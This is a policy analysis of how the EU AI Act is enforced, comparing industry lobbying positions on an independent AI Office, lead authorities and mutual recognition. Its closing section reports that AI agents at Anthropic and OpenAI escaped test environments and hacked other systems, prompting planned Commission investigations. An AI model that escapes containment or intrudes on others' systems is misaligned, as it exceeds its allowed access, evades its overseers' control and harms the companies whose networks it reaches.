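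DIGITALEUROPE thinks separation matters most for the staff who evaluate the most capable models. It points to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests models but does not regulate them. The institute is part of a government department, so it is a better example of separating testers from enforcers than of shielding either from politics.

The same paper proposes an Industry Advisory Council that the independent AI Office would have to consult. The Act already provides for an Advisory Forum, but its members include academics and civil society groups, and DIGITALEUROPE expected companies to get few seats. The plan would make the Office more independent of the Commission but have it work more closely with the companies it supervises.

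By February 2026 the Commission had proposed putting the AI Office in charge of supervising some systems, and DIGITALEUROPE had become more cautious. It said EU-level supervision "can help generate more coherent enforcement", provided that it did not widen the Act's scope, add burdens or diverge from national enforcement for similar systems. DIGITALEUROPE repeated its demand for independence but not its request for wider powers, and did not explain the change. One possible reason is that the proposal also let the Commission assess some systems before they went on sale, and companies might not want an office inside DG CONNECT to have that power.

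The condition about national enforcement addresses a problem that centralisation can create. A model developer's recruitment tool may compete with a start-up's. If the AI Office interprets human oversight more strictly for the developer than national authorities do for the start-up, the developer is at a disadvantage under the same law. DIGITALEUROPE sees the same risk in the labelling of AI-generated content, where both the AI Office and national authorities may enforce Article 50.

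### Why product makers prefer the regulators they have

DIGITALEUROPE wants sectoral supervisors to act as "lead authorities" for AI wherever they already have the necessary tools and access. "Lead" here refers to an industry, not a country. The medical-device regulator would take charge of AI in medical devices, but a manufacturer selling across the EU would still face a medical-device regulator in every member state.

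This is part of a larger request to treat all Annex I products as the Act already treats cars and aircraft. For those, AI requirements apply only once the Commission writes them into the sector's own law. DIGITALEUROPE argues that applying the AI Act directly would strain a system already short of capacity. In 2025 it cited an estimate from TEAM-NB, an association of medical-device assessors, that only about 20 of 44 assessors planned to seek approval under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE also wants a rule that sectoral measures cannot go beyond the Act, to stop each sector from developing its own version of the law.

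An association that complains about fragmentation is therefore asking to keep 27 sets of product regulators. The two positions are compatible, because a lift manufacturer already deals with lift regulators, and moving only AI supervision to Brussels would add another authority. But they suggest that many product makers care more about avoiding an extra regulator than about having a single one.

CCIA Europe's *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also says that enforcement for Annex I "must remain" with authorities that have the necessary expertise. CCIA Europe otherwise welcomes the AI Office's new role, which it expects to make enforcement more consistent, but does not ask for the Office to become independent.

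### Choosing an assessor, and accepting each other's decisions

CCIA Europe's main reservation is about checks before a product goes on sale. Under the Commission's proposal, the Commission could have carried out these checks itself for systems that the AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessor. CCIA Europe feared "deadlocks" and wanted providers to be able to choose another EU or national assessment body. It also wanted the Commission to meet quality and independence standards when acting as an assessor.

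If the AI Office had a six-month queue, every product in that category would wait six months. A choice of assessors would solve this, but companies could then look for the most lenient one, so the safeguard would depend on how strictly governments supervise the assessors. Few systems would be affected, because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, check compliance themselves without an outside assessor.

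For systems that stay with national authorities, CCIA Europe recommends a mutual recognition mechanism, under which these authorities would have to recognise one another's decisions. It gives no details, such as whether the rule would cover bans, findings that a product complies, or both, or what would happen if two authorities reached opposite conclusions on the same day.

### Meta's single enforcer

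In October 2025 Meta complained that the AI Act has no equivalent of the "country-of-origin" principle, under which a company answers mainly to the authorities where it is based, but it did not ask for one. It said that a cross-border procedure alone would fail because there were too many regulators to coordinate. It wanted fewer national enforcers, a mechanism for resolving cross-border cases and one main point of contact. A main point of contact might only reduce paperwork, because the office could forward a company's report to 27 authorities that would each still make a decision.

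In the data-protection chapter of the same submission, Meta asked for "a single lead authority for cross-border cases". The request covers the GDPR, the EU's older ePrivacy rules and "other digital laws", which could include the AI Act, but the submission's AI chapter contains no such request.

Meta (2026) was more definite in its March reply to a Commission review of EU digital law as a whole. It counted more than 270 digital regulators across the member states and said a company offering cross-border services needs one enforcer, either an EU body such as the Commission or a national "one-stop-shop" regulator. Meta also wants one central body to interpret each law for everyone, and suggests considering a merged regulator for all digital matters. On the AI Act itself, it asks only for "clearer central coordination" by the Commission, well-defined roles and more consistent implementation.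 It also complains of overlapping bodies in Brussels, where the AI Office works alongside the AI Board, a Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum.

If the Commission became both the central interpreter and the single enforcer, it would have the combination of powers that DIGITALEUROPE objects to. Meta wants different safeguards. Companies would be able to challenge decisions directly before the EU's Court of Justice and ask it to suspend them in urgent cases. Regulators would also have to assess the effect on innovation and growth before finding a company in breach, in addition to the innovation duty Meta had already proposed.

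The innovation duty could matter as much as the choice of regulator. Meta cites a November 2025 judgment, *Telekom Deutschland*, in which the Court of Justice held that telecoms regulators must weigh all their legal duties, with "no order of priority". Meta concludes that a court can overturn a decision if the regulator ignored innovation. An AI regulator with the same duty would have to consider innovation in every case, which would give companies another ground for appeal. CCIA Europe also wants an innovation mandate for both EU and national regulators. A rights group might accept a single supervisor but oppose one with an innovation mandate.

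### Google's silence on the AI Act

Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025) takes no position on who should supervise AI systems. The paper is unsigned, but the German Bundestag's public lobbying register, the Lobbyregister (2025), lists it among Google's proposals. The paper's AI chapter makes five requests, on model thresholds, transparency deadlines, copyright, high-risk classification and data for correcting bias.

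The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Google wants to raise that threshold to 10^26, partly so that the AI Office can concentrate on the most advanced models.

Google wants the Commission to reinforce its role as the only enforcer of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on competition in large digital markets. It says national investigations and lawsuits are bringing back the fragmentation the law was meant to remove. Google may not want the same for the AI Act, which covers many thousands of businesses, while the Digital Markets Act covers a handful of very large companies.

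Google does agree with the trade associations that companies should be able to report incidents in one place. It wants one EU portal and one form for reporting under several laws, including the AI Act. CCIA Europe proposes a shared platform that would automatically send each report to the relevant authorities, and DIGITALEUROPE wants AI incidents to go through the single entry point that the Commission has proposed for cyber and data incidents. A single reporting point would resolve much of Meta's complaint about notifying 130 authorities, without requiring any government to give up its powers.

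### One recruitment tool under four arrangements

Suppose that in 2028, after the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a company sells employers in all 27 member states software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment comes under point 4 of Annex III, and none of the four exceptions in Article 75 covers an ordinary software company selling such a tool. The table shows who would supervise the company.

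| Arrangement | Tool built on the seller's own model | Tool built on another firm's model |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | AI Office | National authorities in all 27 countries |
| Single EU supervisor | AI Office | AI Office |
| Lead authority | AI Office, unless the new rule replaced Article 75 | Authority in the seller's home country |
| Mutual recognition | AI Office | Whichever national authority decides, with the others bound by its decision |

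The AI Office supervises the model itself in every case, and under current law national authorities supervise the employers who use the tool. So the four arrangements differ mainly in the right-hand column.

Suppose the Danish authority finds that the tool, built on another firm's model, unfairly rejects people who have taken parental leave. Under Article 79 of the Act, it can order the seller to correct the tool and restrict sales if the seller refuses. It must then inform the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the other authorities must also act against the tool. If there is an objection, the Commission decides, and any restriction it upholds applies across the EU.

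So the Act already has a form of mutual recognition for restrictions, but not for favourable findings. If the Portuguese authority examines the tool and closes the case, the Danish one can still open its own. For a seller, the main benefit of CCIA Europe's proposal would be preventing that second case.

It would also allow forum shopping. If a favourable finding bound everyone, the seller would have a reason to invite an early inspection from a lenient or understaffed authority. Requiring authorities to consult one another before closing a cross-border case would reduce the risk, but it would bring back some of the coordination that companies find slow.

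A lead authority would bring back the forum shopping seen under the GDPR, where companies choose their regulator by choosing a home country. This is easier for a multinational than for a start-up with one office. The other authorities would need a way to object to the lead authority's decisions, and the AI Board would need the power to settle disputes, which it now lacks. A single EU supervisor would remove the choice of country. Current law leaves model developers one choice of supervisor, since they can keep a product outside the AI Office's supervision by letting an unrelated company build it, but not by using a subsidiary.

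Companies and their critics mean different things by "forum shopping". GDPR critics use it for companies that base themselves where the regulator is lenient. Meta uses it when criticising "urgency" powers that let other authorities act without waiting for the lead one, and Google uses it for litigants who choose between the Digital Markets Act and ordinary competition law. Meta wants the GDPR's lead authority to have "exclusive competence" in cross-border cases, which might have spared the company its €1.2 billion fine.

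Yet Meta also calls GDPR compliance a "regulatory lottery" in which the result depends on where a company is established or which authority leads the case. That is a much better argument for an EU-level supervisor than for giving one country's authority the final say.

### The objections to central supervision

Lawmakers added exceptions to Article 75 where member states and Parliament refused to give up national control. Most involve the state's own functions or essential services. A government has an obvious reason to keep Commission inspectors away from its border software, and financial supervisors have years of experience with the banks they oversee.

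For an ordinary product like the recruitment tool, the case for national supervision is more practical. A rejected applicant can complain in their own language to an authority that knows local labour law, while the AI Office would need to know the labour law of 27 countries.

A full single supervisor would also need many more staff than the 53 posts in the Commission's estimate, because it would oversee every high-risk system in the EU. The estimate was for a role limited mainly to model developers and the largest platforms. CCIA Europe, an industry group, raises a similar concern about deadlocks.

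An exclusive supervisor also leaves no backup if it fails to act, as GDPR campaigners found with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If the AI Office declines to investigate a developer's chatbot, no national authority can take the case instead.

### How much of this became law

The AI Omnibus gave companies most of what they wanted for model developers and regulated products. It did little for companies that build on other firms' models, so Meta gained more from it than the start-ups in the European AI Forum did.

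| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office supervision of developers' own systems and the largest platforms | CCIA Europe, which welcomed the Commission's proposal | Yes, with exceptions |
| EU-level supervision beyond general-purpose models | DIGITALEUROPE, in 2025 | Partly, for the systems in the row above |
| An AI Office outside the Commission | DIGITALEUROPE | No |
| Existing regulators in charge of AI in Annex I products | Both associations | Largely yes |
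| Mutual recognition of all national decisions | CCIA Europe | No |
| A lead authority for cross-border cases | European AI Forum; Meta, as one option for digital law in general | No |
| Fewer national enforcers | Meta | No, governments still decide how many to appoint |
| Direct appeal to the Court of Justice | Meta, for digital law in general | Yes, against AI Office decisions |

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

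The AI Office may soon face its first major test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

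The Commission already had power over models before the AI Omnibus. If the investigations concern the companies' models, they will show whether the AI Office has the staff and expertise to investigate a leading developer, but they will show much less about whether lawmakers were right to move supervision of chatbots and other systems from national authorities to Brussels.

The Commission may also have to establish that the Act applies at all. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A test that was meant to stay in a simulation but reached real companies' systems does not clearly fall into either category. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to confirm that the exemption covers every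 stage of commercial development until a product goes on sale. On that reading, neither the AI Office nor any national authority could use the Act against a developer whose unreleased system broke into another company's network.
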